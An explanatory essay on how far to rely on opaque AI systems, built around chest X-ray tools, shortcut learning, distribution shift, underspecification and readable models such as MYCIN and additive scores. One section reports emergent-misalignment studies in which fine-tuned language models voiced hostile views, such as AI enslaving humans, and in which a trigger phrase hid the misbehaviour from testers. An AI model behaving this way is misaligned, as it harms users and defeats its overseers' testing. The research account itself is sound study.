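# How far to rely on AI systems whose unforeseen failures cannot be explained

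## The decision: acting on answers that come without reasons

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do work people would otherwise do by judgement, such as reading a medical scan or screening job applications. Most AI systems now in use learned their behaviour from examples. They are often accurate, but when one fails in a kind of case nobody thought to test, frequently even the people who built it cannot explain why. Anyone who acts on the output of such a system has to decide how far to rely on answers that come without reasons.

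### Written rules and fitted numbers

Older software mostly did not pose this problem, because people wrote it from a theory of the subject. MYCIN, a research prototype of the early 1970s, diagnosed bloodstream infections using medical rules that its makers had written by hand. For a given patient, the program could list the rules that had produced the diagnosis, so the list was a true account of how it reached its answer.

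Systems of this kind are still common, and they still go wrong. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples the platforms that decide eligibility for public benefits in Florida, Texas and California, and traces their failures mostly to incorrectly coded rules. A correctly coded rule can also do harm. The paper's example is a rule that refuses benefits after more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women on maternity leave. And no one can keep several thousand interacting rules in mind at once. But the faulty rule is written down, so a person who finds it can work out whom it affects.

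The other way to build a system is to have a program fit a mathematical function to examples, without using the theory. Developers collect examples labelled with the right answers, such as chest X-rays that doctors have marked "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The function is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes how each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function that acts roughly as a threshold. The output goes to the next layer. A large network has millions or billions of weights.

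Training sets those weights. The network starts with some initial weights and produces an answer for each training example. A loss function measures how far each answer is from the label. One common choice is the squared difference, $(y - f_w(x))^2$, where $x$ is the image, $y$ its label as a number and $f_w(x)$ the network's output with weights $w$. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and the process repeats many times. The developers then try the network on a test set of examples kept out of training. If it does well enough, they accept it; if not, they change the settings and train again.

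Nobody supplies a reason at any point in this procedure. The model can learn any pattern in the data that lowers the loss, including a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the right label in the training data but has no lasting connection to that label.

A learned system, one whose behaviour comes from fitting to examples, can still be readable if it is small. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Rystrøm and colleagues use as an example, scores families in a Pennsylvania county from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of recorded facts into a probability. The weights came from historical records, but each is attached to a named fact, so auditors can inspect them and see which facts raise a family's score. In the middle of a large network, a weight on the link between two units usually has no meaning that anyone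 can state.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, belong with the large networks. Developers train them to predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text, then adapt them to other uses. Rystrøm and colleagues class them as a subset of black-box systems, even though they will produce a fluent justification for anything on request, and warn that such a justification need not reflect the actual basis of the output. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that nobody knows at a precise level why a model chooses certain words, or why it occasionally makes a mistake despite usually being accurate. He repeats a colleague's remark that these systems are "grown more than they are built". The position had not changed much by September 2026, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that every leading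 AI laboratory had a team trying to work out what its own models were doing.

### Opacity, and two sources of reasons

*How the machine thinks*, an article on spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems, gives three reasons a system may be opaque. A company or a state may keep its workings secret, the person looking may lack the technical training to read them, or the opacity may come from the nature and scale of machine learning. Disclosure deals with secrecy, and an expert can stand in for an untrained reader. Neither helps much with the third kind of opacity, the one at issue here, where people cannot follow the system's route from input to output even with full access to it.

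Developers have full access to their neural networks. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) points out that they can inspect every weight, even when there are billions, but the network remains opaque because its algorithm took shape during training and nobody wrote it down. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) locates the opacity in the finished model rather than in the training procedure, which students in a first course often program themselves. Stein and Raidl would add that knowing the procedure is not the same as understanding what happens when it runs, since researchers still struggle to explain how the weights move during training and why they settle where they do.

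Most of this literature starts from a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is opaque to a person at a particular time if that person does not then know everything relevant to explaining it. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know all of this, given the kind of being they are. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) concludes from this definition that a system is opaque only to somebody, not in itself, and that better tools for analysis may reduce what is impossible to know. Whether a system is opaque therefore depends partly on the tools now available, and those are the tools that matter to a clinic that has to choose this year.

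Opacity is also different from unpredictability, though the two often go together. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played moves its designers could not fully predict. They could still audit its decisions afterwards and determine why it had chosen a move, according to *Public Constitutional AI* (2024). Designers of large neural networks cannot do this kind of audit.

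People can get reasons for a learned system's answers from an interpretable model or a post hoc explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes an interpretable model as one whose form its makers have restricted, for instance to a handful of variables, so that people can read it. For a post hoc explanation, developers leave the opaque system as it is and use a separate method to produce an account of its output after training.

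The difference matters because a post hoc explanation can misdescribe the model it is meant to explain. Rudin describes a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. In her data, both correlate with race. A second model built to imitate the first could therefore match its predictions quite well with a rule based on race, which the first model does not use. A judge who read that rule would have a plausible but false explanation. A *faithful* explanation describes what actually produced the output. An interpretable model avoids this particular problem because its calculation is itself the explanation. One can accept this argument without accepting Rudin's larger conclusion that opaque models have almost no place in high-stakes decisions.

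### What a missing explanation costs

An unforeseen failure is an error in a kind of case that neither developers nor users had thought to test. New York City's MyCity chatbot produced several. The city launched it to guide business owners through local regulations, and it wrongly told employers, among other things, that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues blame the failure on too little testing in the domain where the city used it. An earlier example comes from the California wildfires of 2018. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) recounts that Google replaced the official air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model, and Rudin lists among the harms of black boxes pollution models that rated highly polluted air as safe to breathe. (That model was secret as well as learned, so the episode cannot show how much of the trouble came from opacity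 in the stricter sense.)

Human experts and hand-written programs also make surprising mistakes, but the user of an opaque system has no way to infer the rest from one mistake. Amazon once trained a system to screen job applications on ten years of résumés, and it came to penalise applications that referred to women's colleges or women's sports. Rystrøm and colleagues attribute the bias to many weak signals that stood in for sex, so an auditor could not have removed it by striking out one rule. Someone who finds one penalised phrase in such a system still doesn't know how many others there are, whereas the author of the six-month unemployment rule could have named everyone it would affect.

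The same difficulty affects repairs. A programmer who corrects a written rule can see what else depends on it. Developers typically correct a network by adding examples of the failed cases and training it further, which may shift a great many weights at once. Stein and Raidl argue that training is sensitive to both the starting weights and the training data, and that removing this sensitivity would change how such systems learn. After the repair, developers can check that the network now handles the cases they know about correctly. That check doesn't show whether the cause is gone or whether the new weights have introduced a failure elsewhere, and developers cannot read this off the network.

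This is also why Amodei says that people keep such systems out of many high-stakes settings. Nobody can fully set the limits of their behaviour, and a few errors could do great harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by Computer Weekly, says that even developers often find the behaviour of general-purpose models hard to predict, and that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict usefulness or risk. Thousands of right answers still give a user some evidence for trusting a system. People also use plenty of answers before anyone knows why they work, which the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls running up intellectual debt.

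### Reliance and its four outcomes

The decision to make about an AI system is whether to rely on it, rather than whether to trust it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig et al., 2022), a paper on explainable AI, follows an older definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when they are uncertain and exposed to harm. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by watching what people do, and the two don't always match. In one experiment the paper cites, participants rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl et al., 2024) describes a judge who distrusts a risk-scoring program after a bad experience but still bases sentences on it, either because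 there is no alternative or to pass on some of the responsibility.

A clinic can set rules for what its doctors do with an output more easily than it can set their attitudes, and only what the doctors do affects patients. The advice is either right or wrong, and the user either follows it or does not, so there are four possible results. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) uses the following names for them.

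| | User follows the advice | User overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | correct adherence | detrimental overriding (underreliance) |
| **Advice is wrong** | detrimental adherence (overreliance) | corrective overriding |

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, notes that a user who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will do well while merely complying with it. Such a user catches none of the system's errors, so a good overall score is not enough to show appropriate reliance.

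In an invented case, a clinic is considering a tool that reads chest X-rays and reports "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" without giving reasons. The tool is an opaque neural network. Its developer tested it on 2,000 images from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, and it was right on 95% of them. None of the 100 errors was a dangerous miss, meaning a serious pneumonia reported as "no pneumonia". Without the tool, the clinic's doctors are right in 88% of cases.

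Suppose that the 95% holds at the clinic and that the tool's errors are independent of the doctors'. In 1,000 patients, the two would agree on the right answer in 836 and on the wrong one in 6. They would disagree in the other 158, with the tool right in 114 and the doctor in 44. A clinic that always followed the tool would get 950 patients right, against 880 without it. A clinic whose doctors always knew which side to take would get 994. Real errors probably overlap more than this, since a blurred image is hard for everyone. With 30 shared errors, the disagreements would split 90 to 20, and there would be less to gain from overriding the tool. In either case, a doctor who knows only that the tool disagrees does best to defer to it every time. To do better, the doctor needs something that identifies the particular cases in which the tool is wrong, which a reason might do if it were faithful.

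Counting outcomes also treats them as equally bad, and they rarely are. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study with community health workers, argues that overreliance is the worse error in such work. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on the ordinary standard of care, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. This is right if the comparison is with having no tool. But a patient at the invented clinic may still go untreated for pneumonia because the doctor overruled a tool that had detected it.

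The developer's figures may understate the harm that overreliance could do at the clinic. None of the errors in the test was a dangerous miss, but all 2,000 images came from hospitals whose data had trained the tool, and the clinic is not one of them. Its patients and X-ray machine may differ from those hospitals' in ways that affect the network's answers and that nobody has thought to check.

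## Working out how the system may fail in cases nobody foresaw

Developers train and test nearly all opaque networks in much the same way, and the weak points of that method suggest where to look for failures, though nobody can list a network's failures by reading its weights.

### What training optimises and what a test shows

The developer of an X-ray tool starts with $n$ labelled images. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th image, $y_i$ for its label and $\ell$ for the loss. Training searches for the function $h$, among all those the network can compute, with the lowest average loss on the examples:

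$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i),\, y_i)$$

This is called empirical risk minimisation. In practice, the program adjusts the weights after each small batch of images rather than after the whole set. Besides the test set, developers usually hold back a tuning set, which they use to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

An average score can hide a group of cases on which a system does badly. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, write the overall loss as $\sum_G \pi_G R_G(h)$, where $\pi_G$ is the share of cases in group $G$ and $R_G(h)$ is the average loss in that group. If a group makes up 1% of the images and the network is wrong on all of them, those errors add only one percentage point to the overall error rate. Fixing them would therefore reduce the overall loss little during training, and a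 person who reads only the overall score will probably not notice them.

If the 2,000 test images in the invented case are a random sample from the same source as the future cases, and nobody used them to choose the model, then 95% is a fair estimate of accuracy on those future cases. Chance would rarely make it wrong by more than about one percentage point. The estimate becomes less reliable if developers keep changing the settings until the test score satisfies them, because the test set has then become a second tuning set. The estimate doesn't apply to cases from a different source. The score also doesn't show which features of the images produced the right answers.

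### Shortcuts

Suppose that one type of scanner prints a small mark in the corner of its images. The hospitals that supplied the developer's data used this scanner mostly for very ill patients, so the mark appears on 95% of the pneumonia images and 5% of the others. A rule that reports "pneumonia" whenever the mark is present, regardless of how the lungs look, is right on 95% of each group. It therefore scores 95% overall, whatever share of the patients has pneumonia.

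At the clinic, the mark appears on half of the images in each group, so the same rule classifies half of each group correctly. Its accuracy is 50%, no better than a coin toss and far below the doctors' 88%.

The developer's score would be the same whether the tool followed this rule or examined the lungs and was right 95% of the time. The rule would also explain why the test had no dangerous misses, provided that every serious case in it went through the marked scanner. At the clinic, the rule would miss half of the serious pneumonias if the mark were as common on those images as on the rest.

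In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. They tested the networks on new X-rays from both systems and on X-rays from a third system in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on both systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those systems and 0.815 on the X-rays from Indiana.

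Much of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so a rule based only on the hospital scored 0.861. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Both scores are well below the pooled 0.931 because recognising the hospital does not help when all the images come from the same one. A separate network trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two systems. It had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most regions of an NIH image were enough to identify the hospital without the token.

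The team then varied the strength of the shortcut deliberately. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When pneumonia was equally common in both systems, the network scored 0.739 on new images from them and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. Anyone choosing between these two networks by their ordinary test scores would have picked the worse one for a new hospital. (The Indiana figures are rough, as only 39 images there showed pneumonia. And in the study's five comparisons between familiar and new hospitals, the drop was clear in only three.)

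COVID-19 detectors were a more extreme case. Many early ones learned from images of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another, so every systematic difference between the sources matched the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt detectors of this kind and found that half of their predictive performance disappeared on images from other hospitals. They then built a dataset they expected to be safer, with both kinds of image from one region of Spain, and found a similar drop. Simpler networks did no better.

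To find out what the detectors were using, they took one image with COVID-19 and one without, and swapped the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected patient and rose about a millionfold for the uninfected one. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. This is much stronger evidence that the detectors used the letters than a drop in accuracy, which could have other causes. However, these figures come from a single pair of images.

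### Why training finds the shortcut first

A network could in principle learn both the scanner mark and the signs in the lungs. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that in one simple setting the shortcut comes first and crowds out the rest. Each of their examples is a list of $d$ values, every one either $+1$ or $-1$. The right label depends on the first two values:

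$$y = -x_1 x_2$$

The label is $+1$ when the two values differ and $-1$ when they match. Neither value alone gives any information about the label. The third value, $x_3$, corresponds to the scanner mark and equals the label with probability $1-\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is the share of exceptions. The remaining values are noise. The network has two layers and learns by the usual batch-by-batch procedure.

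The weights start out small and random. A weight on $x_3$ lowers the loss immediately, whereas weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ help only in the right combination, so the weights on $x_3$ grow exponentially. Soon the network gets most examples right by a wide margin. Those examples then contribute little to the loss, and learning slows while the true rule is still suppressed. The trained network is almost always right when the shortcut agrees with the label and almost always wrong when it doesn't. This happens even with roughly as many examples as the network would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut.

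The proof requires $\lambda$ to shrink towards zero as the examples get longer, so that exceptions to the shortcut almost disappear. In the scanner example they stay at 5%. For a fixed share like this, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule too, while keeping the shortcut in a separate part of itself. The theorem therefore gives the clinic a reason to suspect that the invented tool learned the mark early and still uses it to some extent, but it does not show that the tool relies only on the mark.

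People can see a mark, but they normally cannot see the traces that a camera or file compression leaves in an image. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for these traces in vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other systems to use. In ordinary photo collections, such traces correlate with the subject of the picture. For example, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

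In one experiment, researchers gave each category of picture its own compression setting and varied how often images in the category received it. The more often images received their category's setting, the more the trained network depended on compression. Its accuracy on the original test images fell, while its accuracy on test images compressed by the same scheme rose. A developer who took test images from the same source as the training images would have seen only the rise in accuracy.

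The correlations in real collections are weaker than the strongest ones in this experiment, but they still matter. Networks trained on the larger of two standard photo collections, where compression and category were more closely linked, were more sensitive to compression. The team did not study X-rays, but hospitals also differ in their machines and file formats, and Zech and colleagues suspected that image compression was one of the clues their networks could use.

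### Distribution shift

Shortcuts cause failures when the cases change, but a change of cases can also cause failures in a system that has learned no shortcuts. Distribution shift is any difference between the cases a developer trained and tested a system on and the cases it handles in use.

The simplest change is in how common the disease is. Suppose a tool really does examine the lungs, and is right on 95% of patients with pneumonia and 95% of patients without it. Where 34.2% of patients have pneumonia, as at Mount Sinai, about 91% of its "pneumonia" reports are right. Where 1.0% have it, as in the Indiana data, only about 16% of those reports are right. The tool's accuracy is 95% in both places, but a doctor should rely on its "pneumonia" reports much less where the disease is rare.

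The meaning of a label can also differ between datasets. Mount Sinai's images were labelled positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which was a looser standard than the other two systems used. A network that correctly learned one definition of the disease may therefore look inaccurate when tested against another. DeGrave and colleagues tested this explanation by relabelling their Spanish images so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive. Performance still dropped, which left shortcuts as the better explanation in their case.

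Patients also change over time. Gourabathina and colleagues point out that during the pandemic, the groups of patients that mattered shifted with new variants, vaccination, earlier infections and new treatments. A model tuned to the groups of the first year could fail on those of the third. A tool could also fail at a clinic that tests it once and then replaces its X-ray machine.

A shift can also raise performance. Zech and colleagues mention that a network trained on noisy labels may do better on outside images if a physician chose those images as clear examples. A good result on outside cases needs as much scrutiny as a bad one, because the cases may have been easy.

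### Underspecification

Developers can also get different systems from the same data and instructions. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on examples held back from training but behave differently in new conditions. The data and the loss narrow the choice of model, and the rest depends on chance, for example on the random starting weights.

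Researchers trained several copies of a system that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in the random numbers used in training, and their scores on the ordinary test were nearly the same. On photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data, the scores varied much more. Nobody could have predicted from the ordinary test which copy would score highest on the new camera's photographs.

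Chance also affected which COVID-19 models training produced. Physics World's *machine learning models that detect covid 19 on chest x rays* reports that DeGrave and his colleagues audited hundreds of models because the same training directions can produce a range of different ones.

So two copies of the invented clinic's tool could both score 95% even if one depends on the mark and the other mostly on the lungs. If the developer retrains the tool on the same images and reports the same score, the clinic's experience with the old version may not apply to the new one. The clinic would have to repeat at least its most important checks.

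Many of the differences between equally good models are harmless, and a developer can reduce them by averaging several models. A developer can also reduce them by adding tests that separate the good models from the bad, but somebody must first think of the condition in which the models differ, and nobody has done so for an unforeseen failure.

### Unexpected effects of narrow training

Training a language model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of examples for a particular job. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming exchanges in which the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. On a selected set of open-ended questions about other subjects, the fine-tuned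 model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers.

Two comparisons help to narrow down the cause. In one, the model was trained on code with the same security holes, but the user in the training examples had asked for them for a computer security class. This model showed almost none of the effect, so insecure code was not sufficient by itself, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered. In the other, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a particular trigger phrase. The resulting model misbehaved on unrelated questions only when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would probably have passed the model.

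Other groups have since reproduced the effect with different data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. It appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights, and in some larger models up to 40% of the answers were misaligned. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also found it when they rewarded a model for bad answers instead of showing it examples of them. They largely reversed the effect with further training on a few hundred good examples.

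The percentages depend heavily on which questions the researchers ask, and even the affected models answered most questions normally. They don't measure how often fine-tuned models fail in general, since the training examples were harmful by design. The experiments are still relevant to ordinary use because the failures appeared outside the training task. A company that fine-tunes a model to write code would naturally test the code the model writes, but these failures turned up in conversations about other subjects.

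### Searching for failures before use

Before anyone runs the system, the clinic or developer can start looking for unforeseen failures by listing how the data was collected. The list should cover the hospitals, machines, dates and file formats, who assigned the labels, and why each patient had an X-ray. The clinic or developer then checks whether each item differs between images with the disease and images without it.

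Quite crude differences can go unnoticed. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* (2021), most published COVID-19 detectors used comparison images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. A network could have told many of the infected adults from the children by the size of their ribs. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and one type of scanner stored its images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards. A network could tell the two departments' images apart without error, but Zech and colleagues noticed the difference in scanners only after looking through the images by hand.

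Software can help with this step. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), researchers trained networks that each respond to one suspected difference, such as sharpness or contrast, and checked whether any of them could separate the positive images from the negative ones. The networks could do so in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. That is reassuring, but only about the differences the researchers had thought to include. Collecting more images does not reliably fix the problem, as *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes. In the scanner example, ten times as many images from the same hospitals would contain the same correlation.

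The next step is to test the system separately on each subgroup and at each site. Suppose that half of the 2,000 test images in the invented case show pneumonia. The rule that looks only at the mark would then give these results:

| | Mark present | Mark absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Pneumonia** | 950 images, all right | 50 images, all wrong |
| **No pneumonia** | 50 images, all wrong | 950 images, all right |

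A tool that examined the lungs and was right 95% of the time in every group would get 47 or 48 out of each 50 right. So 100 images in the developer's own test set can clearly distinguish the two explanations, but only if somebody has recorded which images carry the mark.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, made this comparison on real microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer. The images came from two hospitals and differed in colour by hospital. The researchers selected them so that colour matched the diagnosis 98% of the time. Their network scored 99.0% on held-back images with the same correlation. It scored 55.3% on a test set with equal numbers of images from each of the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis, and 9.2% on the worst of the four.

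Testing at the clinic itself needs no list of suspects. If the clinic collects 100 of its own images with reliable diagnoses, the rule that looks only at the mark should get about 50 right instead of 95, and nobody has to know about the mark to see that something is wrong. A rare failure would probably not show up in so few images. (How many cases it takes to put a limit on a rare failure is a matter of statistics, which comes up again with the measurement of reliability.)

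Once investigators suspect that a system relies on a particular feature, they can alter that feature and see whether the answer changes. At the clinic, they would paint out the mark on some images, add it to others, and make random changes of the same size for comparison, as DeGrave and colleagues did. They need this test because a system may not use every pattern in its data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) applies the same test to systems that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In a standard training set for this task, the word "never" is associated with contradiction, so a system might treat the word itself as evidence. Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model propose such patterns, keep those that reliably predict a label, and then edit each pattern out of the text while preserving the meaning. Of the ten patterns they tested on two networks trained on the same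 data, nine affected one network's answers and six affected the other's.

Correcting a network's reliance on a shortcut is less dependable than detecting it. Delzer and Bender compared five methods for reducing a network's reliance on a known shortcut. On the tissue images, these methods raised the score on the balanced test from 55.3% to between 63.2% and 81.3%, still far below 99%. On a second version of the same images with a weaker correlation, the two methods that had done best did not help. The most consistent method overall was one that Bender had helped to develop, and it had the advantage of a second network, trained on balanced data, that stood in for a human expert.

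Four of the five methods also need labels showing which images contain the shortcut. To infer these labels, Delzer and Bender used a technique that computes a heatmap for each image, showing which parts contributed to the answer, and then groups similar heatmaps. It gave no usable labels for four of the nine datasets they tried. With one set of tissue images, it missed the colour difference they were looking for and picked out a black bar that appeared only on healthy tissue, another possible shortcut that they had not planned.

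### What the search still misses

A subgroup can be tested only if somebody has named it. Gourabathina and colleagues prove a related result about training methods that try to protect the worst-off group on a list. Any population made up of several groups contains at least one group whose omission from the list has one of two effects. Either ordinary training already does as well as possible for the groups still listed, or some model that is best for those groups does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training would. The result doesn't imply that every omitted group suffers, but it does show that work on the known groups is no substitute for finding out which groups are missing from the list.

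Their own method needs no list. It adjusts the trained network using held-back examples, giving extra weight to those where the network assigned a low probability to the right answer. Without any information about groups, it achieved the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. The gain over ordinary training was 6.1 percentage points on one set of hospital records and 0.9 on another. However, the method can learn only from errors in data the developer already has. If the mark were on every pneumonia image and on no others, the tool would make no errors in that data by relying on it, so the method would have nothing to correct.

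Small groups are a problem even when somebody has identified them. Delzer and Bender's tuning sets had 200 images, including two from each rare group. With two images, the measured accuracy for a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so choosing between repaired networks on that basis is close to guesswork. A clinic that has seen two patients with a rare lung condition has the same problem.

A system that relies on a shortcut can still pass a test on outside data if the shortcut holds there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can read a patient's sex from an X-ray, and that this ability carries over to new hospitals. If infection is more common in the same sex at the original and new hospitals, a network can use sex to improve its accuracy at both without detecting any sign of disease. They conclude that developers should examine which features a system uses before anyone deploys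 it, even if it has done well on outside data. That is reasonable where such an examination works, but the decision to deploy then depends on explanations that themselves need testing.

Medical practice creates lasting shortcuts of this kind. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" often show the tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. Such a network could do well on stored images from any hospital that uses chest tubes, but in an emergency department it could miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they don't have a tube yet. Similarly, a model once rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them more intensively.

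## Choosing a model whose reasons can be read

A buyer or builder can avoid some of the search for hidden failures by choosing a model simple enough for a doctor or auditor to read and check directly for bad rules. This option dates back at least to MYCIN, a hand-written diagnostic program from the 1970s that let users ask for the reasons behind its conclusions.

### Rules that a doctor could question

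A MYCIN rule linked several conditions to a conclusion and gave a number for the strength of the evidence. Rule 37, for example, assigned a strength of 0.8 to the conclusion that a rod-shaped bacterium of a certain type belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae if the patient had not caught the infection in hospital.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which the program asked whether the patient caught the infection in hospital and the doctor typed WHY. The program printed its current goal, finding the organism's category, followed by the conditions of Rule 37 it had already established and the one it still had to check. A second WHY produced the next goal up, identifying the organism. The command HOW worked in the other direction. The program cited Rule 27 when the doctor asked how it knew the organism's oxygen needs, and when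 asked about a stain test result, it replied that the doctor had supplied that result in answer to question 11.

These answers were faithful because the program kept a record of every goal it pursued and every rule it tried, including why a rule had failed. Its makers built every rule from a library of 60 standard parts, each with an English template, so the program could print any rule as a sentence. It could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. A doctor who asked why it had ruled out streptococcus learned that only one rule could have identified streptococcus, and that this rule required a round bacterium.

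WHY had limits, which Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, discovered when he tried to teach medical students from the rules. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but this appeared nowhere in the program, which could only print the rule. MYCIN also tried competing rules in the order in which people had entered them, so there was often no medical answer to why it considered one disease before another. (Clancey adds that doctors often cannot justify the rules they follow either.)

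*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) reports that MYCIN scored better than practising physicians, and about as well as specialists, on the kinds of cases its makers had in mind. But if a doctor entered cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before that. McCarthy called such programs brittle because they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually give no sign that a case lies outside it.

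When a doctor typed the name of a bacterium that was not in the program, it displayed "unrecognized response", and the doctor knew to look elsewhere. The cholera advice was more dangerous because it looked like any other advice. A list of the rules behind it would have been accurate but would not have mentioned the missing treatment, so the doctor had to know independently that cholera patients need more than an antibiotic.

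### Trees, scores and additive models

A learned model can be just as easy to read. A decision tree sends each case through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an answer. In a rule list, a simpler kind of tree, each question either settles the case or leads to the next one. Rudin gives a list of three rules, learned from records in Broward County, Florida, that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else.

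CORELS, the program that produced this list, looks for the list $f$ that minimises

$$(\text{share of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}) + \lambda \times (\text{number of rules in } f)$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule is worth including only if it lowers the training error by at least one percentage point. Older methods add conditions one at a time, and Rudin warns that they might use 200 conditions when five would be as accurate. Finding the best short list is computationally much harder, but CORELS did it for the Florida data in under a minute.

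A scoring system adds up points instead. Rudin reproduces one that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release. It adds a point for each of four facts, including two or more prior arrests and release between the ages of 18 and 24, and subtracts a point for release at 40 or over. A total of 1 corresponds to a risk of 50%, and a total of 2 to 73%. Physicians have developed hundreds of such scores by hand.

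These models usually use log-odds to turn a total into a risk. If the probability of an event is $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of $s$ correspond to a risk of $1/(1+e^{-s})$, so log-odds of 0 mean a risk of 50%, and negative log-odds mean a risk below 50%.

Additive models keep the sum but replace the fixed points with curves:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_m(x_m)$$

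Here $\beta_0$ is a baseline, each $x_j$ is one fact about the patient, and each $f_j$ is a curve fitted to the data. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line. A person reads a term by finding the patient's value on the horizontal axis of its graph and looking at the height of the curve there. A height above zero raises the predicted risk, and a height below zero lowers it.

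Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted such a model to the risk of dying from pneumonia. Its curve for age, measured in log-odds, is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. If the other terms stay the same, the rise of 0.62 between 50 and 86 nearly doubles the predicted odds of dying. The model also has a few terms for pairs of facts, shown as coloured maps. The map for age and cancer shows that cancer adds most to the predicted risk in the youngest patients.

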